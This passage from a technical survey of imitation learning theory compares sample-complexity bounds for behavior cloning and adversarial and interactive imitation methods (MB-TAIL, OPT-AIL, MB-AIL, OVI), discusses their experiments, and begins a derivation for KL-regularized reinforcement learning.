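| Behavior cloning | Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020 | unknown | deterministic | \|S\|H²/ε | none |
| Behavior cloning | Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020 | unknown | stochastic | \|S\|H²/ε, on average | none |
| Raw total variation matching | Xu and colleagues, 2022 | known | deterministic | \|S\|H²/ε² | none |
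| The same, with inescapable bad states | Xu and colleagues, 2022 | known | deterministic | \|S\|/ε² | none |
| MIMIC-MD | Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020 | known | deterministic | \|S\|H^(3/2)/ε | none |
| Online apprenticeship learning | Shani and colleagues | unknown | any | H³\|S\|\|A\|/ε² | H⁴\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² |
| Linear mixture method | Liu and colleagues | unknown | any | H³d/ε² | H⁴d²/ε² |
| MB-TAIL | Tian Xu and colleagues, 2023 | unknown | deterministic | \|S\|H^(3/2)/ε | H³\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² |
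| Linear method | Luca Viano and colleagues, 2024 | unknown | any | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

With 100 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and an error of 1 point, the formula for cloning a deterministic expert gives a million demonstrations. The formulas for online apprenticeship learning give 400 million demonstrations and 4 trillion episodes, and those for MB-TAIL give 100,000 demonstrations and 40 billion episodes. These worst-case figures are far larger than anything in the experiments. By these formulas, MB-TAIL is the only method that interacts with an unknown environment and needs fewer demonstrations than cloning, by a factor of √H.

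## Behavior cloning re-examined, and what interaction can add (2024 to 2026)

MB-TAIL's √H advantage is relative to a bound for behavior cloning that lets the expert follow a different rule at every step. In 2024, Foster and colleagues proved that cloning needs far fewer demonstrations when the steps share a rule, and their result covers general policy classes as well as tabular policies. This made it harder for adversarial methods to justify the episodes they run, since cloning runs none.

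They assume a finite class Π of policies that contains the expert's, and a total reward between 0 and R in every episode. Setting R = H gives the per-step scale of the previous section, and R = 1 fits a task with a single reward at the end. The learner minimizes the logarithmic loss over the N demonstrations:

π̂ = argmin over π in Π of Σᵢ Σₕ log(1/πₕ(aₕⁱ | sₕⁱ))

### From likelihood to whole trajectories

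The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities do not depend on the policy, so the policy with the smallest loss also gives the recorded trajectories the highest probability. Cloning with this loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation of the expert's distribution over whole trajectories, even though the learner never models the environment.

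The natural measure of error for this estimate is the squared Hellinger distance. For distributions P and Q over trajectories o, it is

D²(P, Q) = Σₒ (√P(o) − √Q(o))²

which is 0 if the two are equal and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. Suppose a candidate policy is at squared distance D² from the expert. The learner can choose it only if it makes the demonstrations at least as likely as the expert's own policy does. Markov's inequality, applied to the square root of the likelihood ratio, shows that this happens with probability at most

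(Σₒ √(P(o)·Q(o)))^N = (1 − D²/2)^N ≤ e^(−N·D²/2)

This is the earlier calculation for deterministic experts with D²/2 in place of the disagreement probability. Adding up the failure probabilities of all |Π| candidates gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N

for the policy that the learner picks. The bound does not contain H, and it holds for stochastic experts too.

To relate distance to return, suppose the expert is deterministic and let ρ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's at least once in an episode.

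- The expert never produces a trajectory with a departure, so each of these trajectories contributes its full probability under the learner to D². Therefore ρ ≤ D².
- Until the first departure, the learner's trajectories have the same distribution as the expert's. The probability of a departure is therefore the same whether one follows the learner or follows the expert and asks what the learner would have done.
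- Episodes without a departure earn the learner what they would earn the expert, and a departure costs at most R. The shortfall is therefore at most Rρ.

Together these give a shortfall of at most 2R log(|Π|/δ)/N. (The published theorem has a larger constant.)

The older compounding-error bound multiplies the average error rate per step, which is of order log|Π|/N, by both the episode length H and the maximum total reward R. The factor of H is unnecessary for a learner that matches every demonstration, because its chance ρ of making an error anywhere in the episode is itself at most of order log|Π|/N. With 1,100 candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, ρ is at most 0.002. In an episode of 100 steps worth up to a point each, the learner loses at most 0.2 points on average, while the older bound gives about 10.

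Minimizing the number of disagreements with the expert also achieves the better rate if every policy in the class is deterministic and the learner matches the data perfectly. But if optimization leaves an average error of ε per step, the loss in return can reach order RHε. With the logarithmic loss, an optimization error of ε per trajectory adds only order Rε.

The bound on D² does not involve the reward, so it holds for all reward functions at once. For a deterministic expert, cloning therefore has the fast rate in the imitation gap itself, over any reward class with totals between 0 and R. The bound depends on the size of the policy class but not on the size of the reward class.

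### When the horizon drops out

The number of candidate policies can depend on H. In the table, Π₁ is the class of rules available at a single step, and the entries omit constants and the dependence on δ.

| Reward scale | Rule shared across steps | Separate rule for each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total at most R | R·log\|Π\|/N | HR·log\|Π₁\|/N |
| Up to 1 per step | H·log\|Π\|/N | H²·log\|Π₁\|/N |

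The horizon drops out of the bound only if the total reward is bounded and every step uses the same policy. In a tabular problem with a separate policy for each step, log|Π| is H|S| log|A|, which brings back the factor of H² from the earlier tabular bounds. Neural networks normally use the same parameters at every step, so they are closer to the case in the middle column.

Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps and rewards scaled to keep the expert's total constant. The shortfall hardly changed with episode length for the walker and shrank slightly in BeamRider, but it grew when a small language model had to complete longer strings of brackets. In that task, the expert network's weights also grew with string length, which suggests that longer strings require a richer policy class.

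### Stochastic experts

The argument about departures fails for a stochastic expert, because even two runs of the same policy will disagree. Foster and colleagues instead consider how much the expert's random choices affect its return:

σ² = Σₕ E[(Qₕ(s, a) − Vₕ(s))²]

Here Q and V are the expert's value functions, and the average is over the expert's trajectories. The difference Q − V, called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the expert's average choice in that state. The sum of the advantages along a trajectory has mean zero and variance σ² under the expert, and its mean under the learner is exactly minus the shortfall. If the two trajectory distributions are close in Hellinger distance, the learner's mean can differ from zero by at most roughly √(σ²D²).

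A few of the learner's trajectories might still have enormous sums. The proof handles them by stopping the sum once it exceeds order R times a logarithm, which rarely happens under the expert and therefore rarely under a learner close to it. The resulting shortfall is at most of order

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/N) + R log N · log(|Π|/δ)/N

The first term, which has the slow rate, vanishes if the expert is deterministic or randomizes only among equally good actions. Randomness in the environment does not count toward σ², which never exceeds R².

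If the expert tosses a fair coin at each of 100 steps to choose between an action worth 1 point and an action worth 0, σ² is 25. If a single toss at the start decides between 100 points and 0, σ² is 2,500 and the slow term is ten times as large. For the imitation gap, the relevant σ² is the largest over the reward class, so the slow rate applies again if the class can reward one of the expert's random choices over another.

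### What the lower bounds rule out

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell designed DAgger to avoid compounding errors by querying the expert in the states the learner reaches. Foster and colleagues proved that, for some policy classes, their own bound cannot be improved by such queries.

Their example has two states, and the agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode. One state is rare, with a starting probability of 1/(56N). The two candidate experts differ only in that state, where the right action earns a point at every step. After N episodes, the learner has probably never seen the rare state, so it has to guess. Its expected loss is at least of order H/N, which matches the upper bound for cloning. As in the earlier tabular limit, queries do not make rare states easier to reach. The example otherwise favors interaction, since a wrong action loses only one point and the expert could recover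 immediately.

A similar result holds for stochastic experts. For any σ² between H and H², there is a problem with two candidate policies in which every method, with or without queries, loses at least order √(σ²/N) with probability at least 1/8. The tabular 1/N rate for stochastic experts is consistent with this because it applies to the average loss over datasets.

These theorems show that interaction is not necessary in general when the policy class contains the expert, though it may still help for particular classes. When the policy uses a separate rule for each step, the bound for a version of DAgger replaces the factor R in the cloning bound with μ, the most that one wrong action can reduce the total reward if the expert takes over afterwards. When all steps share one rule, the DAgger bound is of order μH log|Π|/N, which is usually no better than the cloning bound.

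The H/N limit also applies to adversarial imitation. The two candidate experts act in the same environment, whose dynamics are known, so unlabeled episodes add no information. Such episodes do help in other problems, as MIMIC-MD's use of known dynamics showed.

Foster and colleagues also constructed problems in which querying the expert helps greatly. In one, the expert never visits the state where its action would reveal which of two candidates it is. An interactive learner can go to that state and query the expert, so it needs only order log(1/δ) episodes. An adversarial learner could reach the same state but could not query the expert there. Later work looked for less contrived conditions under which queries help.

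### Noisy experts

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who makes random mistakes. At each step, the expert follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and a noise policy ν with probability η. The learner sees only the noisy behavior but has to match the return of the clean policy.

If the learner has only demonstrations, the number it needs grows exponentially with H once η is above order 1/H, even if it knows η and ν. This is because an early mistake can take the rest of a demonstration to states the clean expert would never visit. With η = 0.1 and 100 steps, only about one demonstration in 38,000 contains no noise.

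Querying the noisy expert solves this problem. A learner that already acts well in the early steps reaches the right later states by itself, and repeated labels there reveal the clean action beneath the noise. Sriraman and colleagues proved that, if η and ν are known, order

H² log|Π|/(ε²(1 − η)²)

rounds of interaction suffice for an error of ε, and that this is optimal up to a factor of H. If the noise is unknown but the clean expert is deterministic, the number of rounds is of order

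log|Π|/(ε(1 − η(1 + ρ))²)

where ρ now denotes the largest probability that ν gives to any action. This requires η to be not too large. The bound has the fast rate and does not depend on the horizon.

The gain comes entirely from labels on the learner's own states. An adversarial learner could reach those states by running episodes without labels, but it would not observe what the expert does there. The usual adversarial objective would also have the wrong target, because the demonstrations estimate the noisy expert's occupancy measure.

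### Policy classes that leave out the expert

Researchers often attribute the practical success of interaction to misspecification, meaning that no policy in Π equals the expert's. A small network might be unable to represent a large one, or a robot might lack a sensor that the human demonstrator relies on. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, asked how close a learner can come to the best policy in such a class. They looked for guarantees of the form

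D²(learner, expert) ≤ C · min over π in Π of D²(π, expert) + statistical error

where the statistical error vanishes as N grows.

For cloning with the logarithmic loss, C can be as large as order H even in well-behaved classes. If the best policy is at squared distance 0.001 and H is 100, cloning may end up at a squared distance of order 0.1, no matter how many demonstrations it has. In the worst case C is infinite, because a policy's loss is infinite if it gives probability zero to even one recorded action. The guarantee for cloning does not worsen with H under the stronger condition that some policy in Π is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence.

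Rohatgi and colleagues showed that an existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, achieves a constant C from the demonstrations alone, but it requires a min-max optimization that is impractical for large classes. A more practical modification of the logarithmic loss reduces C to order H, up to logarithmic factors, if the learner can see the expert's action probabilities. Minimizing a sum of separate losses for each step cannot do better than order H, even with the objectives that interactive methods such as DAgger use.

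Part of the obstacle is computational. For policies that choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a linear function, a standard cryptographic assumption implies that C must grow almost polynomially with H under any efficient algorithm. With two actions per step, polynomial-time algorithms can reduce C to about H/k for any fixed k, but they need more computation as k grows.

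These theorems therefore do not show that misspecification makes interaction necessary. A constant C requires neither queries nor episodes, and queries alone do not let methods based on per-step losses overcome the barrier. Interactive methods with a different kind of objective might still help.

### Representing values instead of policies

A learner that cannot represent the expert's policy may still represent the expert's Q-function. For example, the expert might choose among equally good actions by a complicated rule that doesn't affect the return. Viano and colleagues also describe a family of problems in which the observations contain a lot of irrelevant detail that influences the expert's actions. A two-dimensional class of value functions covers the whole family, but a policy class that contains every expert must be exponentially large.

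Their method, OVI, needs only a class 𝒬 that contains the expert's Q-function. It rests on an identity for the shortfall:

V(π^E; r) − V(π; r) = Σₕ E over the learner's states of [Qₕ(s, expert's action) − Qₕ(s, learner's action)]

The learner does not know the expert's Q-function, so a second player chooses the function in 𝒬 that makes the difference largest. The resulting game is like the adversarial one, except that the payoff depends on the expert's actions in states the learner visits, and the learner has to query the expert for those actions.

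OVI trains the policy one step at a time. It runs the policies it has already learned for the earlier steps, queries the expert in the states they reach, and then plays the game for the current step with exponential updates. This keeps the distribution of states fixed while the policy for that step changes. With total rewards of at most R, the number of queries is at most of order

H⁵R⁴ log|A| log|𝒬|/ε⁴

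up to logarithms. For convex classes, the dependence on ε improves to 1/ε². The benefit is that log|𝒬| replaces log|Π|, while the rate in ε is slower than cloning's.

In experiments on four simulated control tasks, the expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner was the same size but got worse as it shrank. OVI still did well when the learner had two units per layer.

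Demonstrations alone are not enough under this assumption. Viano and colleagues constructed two-step problems with only two candidate Q-functions in which any learner without interaction needs order |S|/ε demonstrations. A learner that chooses actions by their values alone can fail however many demonstrations it has. Suppose the left and right rooms are equally good for an expert, who always goes left, and the two candidate Q-functions disagree only about the correct action in the right room. The learner enters the right room half the time and then has to guess, so it loses a quarter of a point on average.

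The guarantee for OVI depends on querying the expert, so it does not apply to adversarial imitation. Another theorem in the same paper is more relevant to adversarial methods, because they start from a class of rewards. Even if the learner knows the reward function exactly and can query the expert, some two-step problems require order |S|/ε rounds of interaction. The reward identifies the states worth reaching but not the actions that lead there. To find those actions, the learner must either copy the expert or try actions and see where they lead. Episodes can therefore replace some demonstrations, but a small reward class alone cannot keep the numbers of episodes and demonstrations both small. Bounds that avoid |S| need a further assumption about the dynamics, the value functions or the policy.

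## General function approximation and the price of randomness (2024 to 2026)

OPT-AIL and MB-AIL are adversarial methods built on such assumptions, and their guarantees cover any kind of function class, including neural networks. OPT-AIL (Xu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a suitable class of value functions, while MB-AIL (Li and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) assumes a suitable class of environment models. Both methods use demonstrations only to estimate the expert's return, so the number of demonstrations they need depends on the size of the reward class rather than the policy class.

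### OPT-AIL: exploring without bonuses

The exploration bonuses of the tabular and linear methods depend on visit counts or on the directions that past features cover, and neither carries over easily to a neural network. Xu and colleagues replaced the bonus with one extra term in a training objective. Each round of OPT-AIL has four steps:

1. Run the latest policy for one episode and add the trajectory to the dataset.
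2. Update the reward with a no-regret algorithm. The loss of a reward function r in a given round is the learner's total reward in that round's episode minus the average total in the N demonstrations.
3. Fit a Q-function to the new reward by minimizing BE(Q) − λ · max over a of Q₁(s₁, a), where BE(Q) is an estimate of the squared Bellman error on all past episodes and s₁ is the starting state.
4. Take as the next policy the one that always picks the action with the highest Q-value.

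After K rounds, the algorithm outputs one of the K policies at random.

The Bellman error of Q is the difference between Qₕ(s, a) and its target, the reward plus the expected value of the next state. The learner sees only one next state at a time, so the squared error it measures also includes the randomness of the transition. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. The correct value is 5, which differs from every recorded outcome by 5, so its average squared error is 25. A wrong value of 7 has an average squared error of 29. OPT-AIL subtracts the smallest average squared error that any function in the class achieves, which is 25 here. This leaves 0 for the correct value and 4, the square of 7 − 5, for the wrong one. The subtraction works only if the class contains the correct target, which is why the analysis needs Bellman completeness.

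The term with λ favors Q-functions that predict a high return from the starting state. An inflated prediction increases the Bellman error where past episodes determine the values, but not elsewhere, so the learner moves toward states it knows little about. It then either earns the predicted return or collects data that contradict the prediction.

### How much optimism

The choice of λ follows from a short calculation, given here without constants and lower-order terms. Let oₖ be the amount by which the Q-function of round k overestimates the return of its own policy, and let bₖ be its squared Bellman error on the earlier policies. Xu and colleagues assume that the environment has a small generalized eluder coefficient d, which means that

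Σₖ oₖ ≤ (μ/2) Σₖ bₖ + d/(2μ) for every μ > 0

With a small d, a Q-function that fits the past episodes cannot keep making large errors on new ones.

The true optimal Q-function is also a candidate in step 3, and its Bellman error is zero apart from a statistical error C, which grows with H and with the logarithms of the covering numbers. The chosen Q-function has an objective at least as good, so its predicted return is at most (C − bₖ)/λ below the best possible return. The policy player's loss relative to the expert in round k is therefore at most (C − bₖ)/λ + oₖ. Summing over the rounds and setting μ = 2/λ cancels the bₖ and leaves

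KC/λ + dλ/4

This is smallest at λ = 2√(KC/d), where it equals √(KCd). Dividing by K gives an average loss of √(Cd/K), so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of Cd/ε² episodes.

### The bounds and the comparison with cloning

With rewards of up to 1 per step, Xu and colleagues proved that the learner's shortfall under the true reward is at most ε, plus optimization errors, if

- N is of order H² log 𝒩(R)/ε², and
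- K is of order H⁴ d log(𝒩(R)·𝒩(Q))/ε²,

where 𝒩(R) and 𝒩(Q) are the largest covering numbers of the reward class and the Q-function class at any single step. The optimization errors are the reward player's average regret and the error in minimizing the objective for Q, divided by λ. The theorem therefore tolerates imperfect training. For a convex reward class with convex losses, projected gradient steps keep the average regret at order 1/√K. In nonconvex cases, an algorithm that adds random noise to the past losses achieves the same order.

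For linear dynamics with m features, these bounds become H²m/ε² demonstrations and H⁵m²/ε² episodes. The earlier linear method of Luca Viano and colleagues needs the same number of demonstrations but H⁴m³/ε² episodes, so OPT-AIL needs fewer episodes when m is larger than H.

Xu and colleagues also report an improvement by a factor of H over behavior cloning, whose worst-case bound is H³ log|Π₁|/ε² demonstrations, where Π₁ is the class of single-step policies. This comparison assumes a stochastic expert with a separate policy for each step. Separate policies add a factor of H to the cloning bound, but separate reward functions add none to the adversarial bound, because the return is a sum over steps and each step contributes its own estimation error of order √(log 𝒩(R)/N). The advantage therefore disappears if the expert uses one policy throughout. For a deterministic expert, OPT-AIL lacks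 the fast rate that cloning and the best tabular adversarial method achieve. Xu and colleagues list this gap as an open problem and also hope to remove the completeness assumption.

### Control experiments with OPT-AIL

The neural-network version trains the reward on all past episodes at once, with a gradient penalty. This is an instance of follow-the-regularized-leader, a standard no-regret algorithm that minimizes the sum of all past losses plus a regularizer. The regret argument therefore also helps explain why reusing old episodes to train the discriminator works well. The targets for the Q-function come from a slowly updated copy of its network, which replaces the subtraction described above, and a separate policy network approximates the greedy policy.

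Xu and colleagues tested this version on eight simulated tasks from the DMControl benchmark, using 1, 4, 7 or 10 demonstrations from a trained agent and five random seeds. They compared it with behavior cloning, IQ-Learn and three other recent methods, all in the same codebase. After 500,000 interactions with the environment, OPT-AIL matched or outperformed the other adversarial methods on every task. With one demonstration, it was the only method to come close to the expert on Finger Spin, Walker Run and Hopper Hop. The comparison left out the earlier methods with theoretical guarantees because their bonuses are hard to combine with neural networks. It therefore provides no evidence on whether the new form of optimism explores better than a bonus.

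In 2026, Tian Xu and colleagues added a model-based variant in *Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*. The group's code repository, LAMDA-RL's *OPT-AIL*, has separate scripts for the two versions. A model-based learner can reuse one estimate of the transition probabilities for every reward the reward player proposes, whereas a Q-function needs refitting each time. Planning in a model also makes Bellman completeness unnecessary, because the model class only has to contain the true dynamics.

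### MB-AIL: planning in the most favorable plausible model

Li and colleagues analyzed a model-based method of this kind. MB-AIL updates the reward much as OPT-AIL does, with one reward function for all steps. It then replaces the Q-function with two operations on a class P of transition models:

1. Calculate the probability that each model gives to all the transitions observed so far, and keep every model whose log-likelihood is within β of the best.
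2. Among all pairs of a policy and a remaining model, choose the pair with the highest predicted return under the current reward. Run that policy in the next episode.

The threshold β has to be large enough to keep the true model in the set. For any fixed wrong model, the ratio of its likelihood to the true model's has an expected value of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds e^β with probability at most e^(−β). Summing this probability over |P| models and K rounds shows that β = log(K|P|/δ) keeps the true model in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million models, a thousand episodes and δ = 0.05, this β is about 24, so the learner discards a model only if it makes the data billions of times less likely than the best model does. The published value of β is four times as large.

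Because the true model stays in the set, the predicted return is never below the expert's true return under the current reward. If the prediction is too high, the episode tends to produce transitions that are unlikely under the chosen model, and that model eventually drops out of the set. The analysis assumes a planner that can search over all the pairs, which is computationally hard for a large class.

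### Bounds that depend on the variance

Li and colleagues cap the total reward of an episode at 1. Let v_E be the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in R, and let v be the largest variance for any policy that the planner can choose. The imitation gap is at most ε, up to logarithmic factors, if

- N is of order v_E · log 𝒩(R)/ε² + log 𝒩(R)/ε, and
- K is of order [1 + v · (d log 𝒩(P) + log 𝒩(R))]/ε² + [d log 𝒩(P) + log 𝒩(R)]/ε.

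Here d is the eluder dimension of the model class, calculated from Hellinger distances between models. Researchers call such bounds second-order because they depend on a variance, and horizon-free because H appears only inside logarithms. On the same scale, OPT-AIL's bound on episodes still contains a factor of H².

For the demonstrations, the variance comes from Bernstein's inequality. For N independent returns between 0 and 1 with variance v, the average misses the true mean by at most

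√(2v log(2/δ)/N) + 2 log(2/δ)/(3N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the expert succeeds in 99 percent of episodes, so the variance of its return is about 0.01. With 1,000 candidate rewards, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error by 0.073. If the variance is this small for every candidate reward, Bernstein's inequality bounds it by 0.022.

However, v_E is a maximum over the whole reward class. If the successful expert goes around an obstacle on the left or the right at random, and R contains a reward for going left, then v_E is 0.25 and Bernstein's inequality gives 0.080, slightly worse than Hoeffding's. So even an expert that reliably completes the real task has a small v_E only if its return is predictable under every reward that the reward player might choose.

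### The optimizer's own error

Li and colleagues assume a fixed starting state, so if the dynamics and all the policies are deterministic, each policy always produces the same trajectory and both variances are zero. The bound on N then has the fast rate. The bound is still loose in this case, because every demonstration is identical and one is enough to determine the expert's return exactly under every reward.

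The bound on K keeps a 1/ε² term because the reward player's regret is of order √K even without noise. The reward player must choose a reward before seeing how the next policy responds, and its losses are linear in that reward. No online algorithm can guarantee regret below order √K for such losses against every possible opponent. The average regret is then of order 1/√K, which falls to ε only after about 1/ε² rounds. Each round uses a new episode, so this limit on optimization also increases the number of episodes needed. For ε = 0.01, this term alone is of order 10,000 episodes.

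Li and colleagues recover the 1/ε rate by allowing a gap of ε plus the optimization error, so they need no extra episodes to reduce that error. Their upper bound does not show that deterministic systems need 1/ε² episodes, because the policy player is not trying to maximize the reward player's regret.

### What each method pays for

If the expert is optimal for some reward in R, that reward and the true dynamics determine its policy, apart from ties. A policy class with one policy for each pair of a reward in R and a dynamics model in P has at most |R|·|P| members, so log|Π| is at most log|R| + log|P|. Behavior cloning learns everything about the policy from demonstrations, whereas MB-AIL learns the dynamics from its own episodes and needs demonstrations only because the reward is unknown. If R contains a single reward, the learner needs no demonstrations, and the task becomes ordinary reinforcement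 learning.

That task can still require many samples, as Viano and colleagues showed with two-step problems. The bounds for MB-AIL avoid a dependence on |S| only when the model class is small and has a small eluder dimension.

Different kinds of randomness also affect the methods. For a given reward and a fixed starting state, the variance of the expert's return is the sum of a part due to the expert's random choices and a part due to the environment. Only the expert's part, written σ² below, enters the slow term for cloning with the logarithmic loss, while both parts enter v_E. The table compares the numbers of demonstrations that Li and colleagues derive for an error of ε, to leading order.

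| Expert | Dynamics | Behavior cloning | MB-AIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stochastic | random | σ² log\|Π\|/ε² | v_E log 𝒩(R)/ε² |
| stochastic | deterministic | σ² log\|Π\|/ε² | v_E log 𝒩(R)/ε² |
| deterministic | random | log\|Π\|/ε | v_E log 𝒩(R)/ε² |
| deterministic | deterministic | log\|Π\|/ε | log 𝒩(R)/ε |

A delivery robot illustrates the case for adversarial imitation. The building has 10,000 positions, the robot has four actions, and the reward is 1 for reaching a goal that could be any of 100 rooms. The expert is deterministic, but the floor is slippery. There are 4^10,000 ways to assign an action to each position, so log|Π| is about 13,900. With δ = 0.05, the cloning bound 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N falls to 0.05 at about 555,000 demonstrations. For the adversarial learner, about 6,600 demonstrations keep 2ε_E, their contribution to the gap, below 0.05 for all 100 rewards, even with the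 largest possible variance. The adversarial learner learns how the floor behaves from its own episodes.

Cloning has the smaller bound in a greenhouse where the expert opens the vents whenever the temperature exceeds a fixed threshold, which is one of ten candidates. The weather largely determines the harvest, and the reward class contains 1,000 ways of valuing different crops. For the same error, the cloning bound requires 212 demonstrations, and the adversarial bound requires about 8,500. For an error of 0.01, they require about 1,060 and 212,000. The weather makes the average harvest a noisy measurement, but it doesn't affect how well a demonstration shows the expert's rule.

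Li and colleagues interpret the third row of the table as a fundamental difference between the approaches, because cloning only has to match actions, while adversarial imitation has to match an occupancy measure that depends on random dynamics. Earlier tabular work suggests the difference is less general, since MB-TAIL is also adversarial but has the fast rate in N for deterministic experts even when the environment is random. A learner in the greenhouse could run a cloned policy as MB-TAIL does, using the weather from thousands of its own episodes in place of the weather in a few hundred demonstrations. MB-AIL instead averages the recorded returns directly, which makes it sensitive to the environment's randomness.

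### A locked door and a hidden lever

To test how far these bounds can improve, Li and colleagues constructed a family of hard problems. One can picture each episode as starting in front of a door with p switches, next to a random pattern of q marks. The door opens with probability 1/2, plus a small amount for each correct switch and minus the same amount for each incorrect one. If it stays shut, the agent earns nothing for the rest of the episode. If it opens, the agent pushes a lever left or right at every remaining step, and a hidden rule determines the better direction from the marks.

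The correct switch settings are part of the dynamics and the lever rule is part of the reward, with log|P| of order p and log|R| of order q. The expert randomizes in both parts, with a bias toward the correct choices. In each episode, the learner sees whether the door opened but never sees the reward for the lever, so it can learn the lever rule only from demonstrations.

For this family, the theorem of Li and colleagues states that, up to constants, any method needs at least

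N ≥ v/ε² and K ≥ v · (log|P|)² · e^(−N)/ε²

The proof of the lower bound on N uses problems in which the expert's bias at the lever is of order ε, and detecting that bias takes order 1/ε² observations. This rate matches the upper bound for MB-AIL except for the factor log 𝒩(R), which Li and colleagues expect to be hard to remove. One constant in their published proof is wrong. At the theorem's failure probability of 1/2, it makes the lower limit on N negative, because log 2 is greater than 1/2. The rate does not depend on this proof, since an earlier lower bound by Foster and colleagues for stochastic experts has the same order.

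The factor e^(−N) appears because the demonstrations also reveal the switch settings. In the problems behind the bound on K, the expert sets each switch correctly with probability 3/4. A majority vote over 51 demonstrations then gets a particular switch wrong with probability below 0.2 percent, and this probability falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. A learner with enough demonstrations can copy the switches and needs no episodes to learn what they do.

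The interaction bound therefore shrinks quickly as demonstrations are added. With v = 0.25, log|P| = 100 and ε = 0.002, it falls below one episode after about 20 demonstrations, ignoring constants. The bound on N requires about 62,500 demonstrations for the same accuracy. Li and colleagues describe MB-AIL as minimax-optimal in its use of episodes when demonstrations are few, meaning that no method does better in the worst case. But a learner with enough demonstrations to satisfy the bound on N has so many that the interaction bound requires no exploration. The construction confirms that demonstrations and episodes carry different information, but it leaves open how many episodes an accurate learner needs.

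### Three simulated robots

For their experiments, Li and colleagues replaced the set of plausible models with seven neural networks. In each round, the program simulates a trajectory in each network and keeps the one with the highest predicted return. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the stored trajectories. Each method received 64 demonstrations, and the scores are averages over three random seeds.

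| Task | Expert | Behavior cloning | Generative adversarial imitation | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

MB-AIL and OPT-AIL did about equally well on Hopper, and OPT-AIL was slightly ahead on Walker2d, so the large difference in final scores comes from Humanoid alone. MB-AIL also reached its best performance in fewer interaction steps than OPT-AIL: about 60,000 instead of 210,000 on Hopper, 120,000 instead of 320,000 on Walker2d, and 90,000 instead of 220,000 on Humanoid. The Humanoid figures are not directly comparable, since OPT-AIL leveled off at about a third of the expert's score. Learned models often reduce interaction even when the reward is known, so the reduction here may have little to do with how MB-AIL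 imitates. The comparison also omits IQ-Learn, which had nearly matched the expert on a Humanoid task with one demonstration.

To check whether rewards are simpler than policies, Li and colleagues varied the size of MB-AIL's networks on Walker2d. Halving the width of the reward network lowered the score only from 4,170 to 4,110, while reducing the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer lowered it to 705. They take this as evidence that the reward class is usually much smaller than the policy class. But networks with 256 units per layer are common in reinforcement learning for this robot, so the low score may reflect a training problem rather than a network too small to represent the policy. The result also casts doubt on the scores of the cloning baseline, which used 256 units per layer. A larger network might have narrowed the gap on Humanoid.

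The experiments on these robots don't test the third row of the table, because the simulator is deterministic once an episode has started. Li and colleagues varied the randomness separately in a 9 by 9 grid, where each move went in the intended direction with a probability between 0.45 and 0.75. With one demonstration, both cloning and the online learner improved as the moves became more reliable, and the online learner did better than cloning at every level of reliability. In another test, the online learner did no better than cloning when each cell had its own reward, but it came close to the best possible score when larger blocks of cells had to share one.

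The online learner in the grid was much simpler than MB-AIL. It received a reward of one for any state-action pair that appeared in the demonstration and used ordinary Q-learning to maximize that reward. Because it had no reward player and no learned model, it can illustrate the benefit of practice and of a coarse reward, but it cannot test the variance terms in MB-AIL's bounds.

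## How a KL penalty speeds up learning when the reward is known (2023 to 2025)

In general, OPT-AIL and MB-AIL need on the order of 1/ε² episodes to reach an error of ε. A learner with a KL penalty on its policy can do so with on the order of 1/ε episodes, if we measure the error on the penalized objective. This gain does not come from the reward player, so it is easiest to study in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward function is fixed and the learner observes the rewards it earns.

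### The KL-regularized value

The penalty discourages the learner from departing from a reference policy π^ref, which is fixed and known in advance. When language models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, for example, the reference is usually the model as it was before this training. With a penalty of weight τ > 0, the value of a policy π from step h onward is

Vₕ^π(s) = E_π[Σₜ₌ₕ..H (rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − τ log(πₜ(aₜ | sₜ)/πₜ^ref(aₜ | sₜ))) | sₕ = s]

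In each state the learner visits, its average penalty is τ times the KL divergence of its action probabilities from the reference's. If the reference is uniform, this divergence is log|A| minus the entropy of the learner's action probabilities, so the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus minus a constant. If the reference never takes some action, the penalty for taking it is infinite.

The optimal policy for this objective follows from a modified version of the usual backward calculation, known as the soft Bellman equations:

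Q*ₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[V*ₕ₊₁(s′)]

V*ₕ(s) = τ log Σₐ πₕ^ref(a | s) · e^(Q*ₕ(s, a)/τ)

π*ₕ(a | s) = πₕ^ref(a | s) · e^((Q*ₕ(s, a) − V*ₕ(s))/τ)

The second line replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth approximation. The third line is a Gibbs policy, which multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the Q-value. It concentrates on the best actions as τ approaches zero and approaches the reference policy as τ grows.

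To check these formulas, suppose the learner chooses its action in state s with probabilities p(a) and acts optimally afterwards. By the third line, Q* equals V* + τ log(π*/π^ref), so the learner's value is

Σₐ p(a)[Q*(a) − τ log(p(a)/π^ref(a))] = V* − τ Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/π*(a)) = V* − τ KL(p ‖ π*)

This is largest when p = π*, and any other choice costs exactly τ times its KL divergence from π*. A policy that also departs from π* later loses, in addition, its expected shortfall from the next state onward. Repeating the argument for each step gives the shortfall of any policy π:

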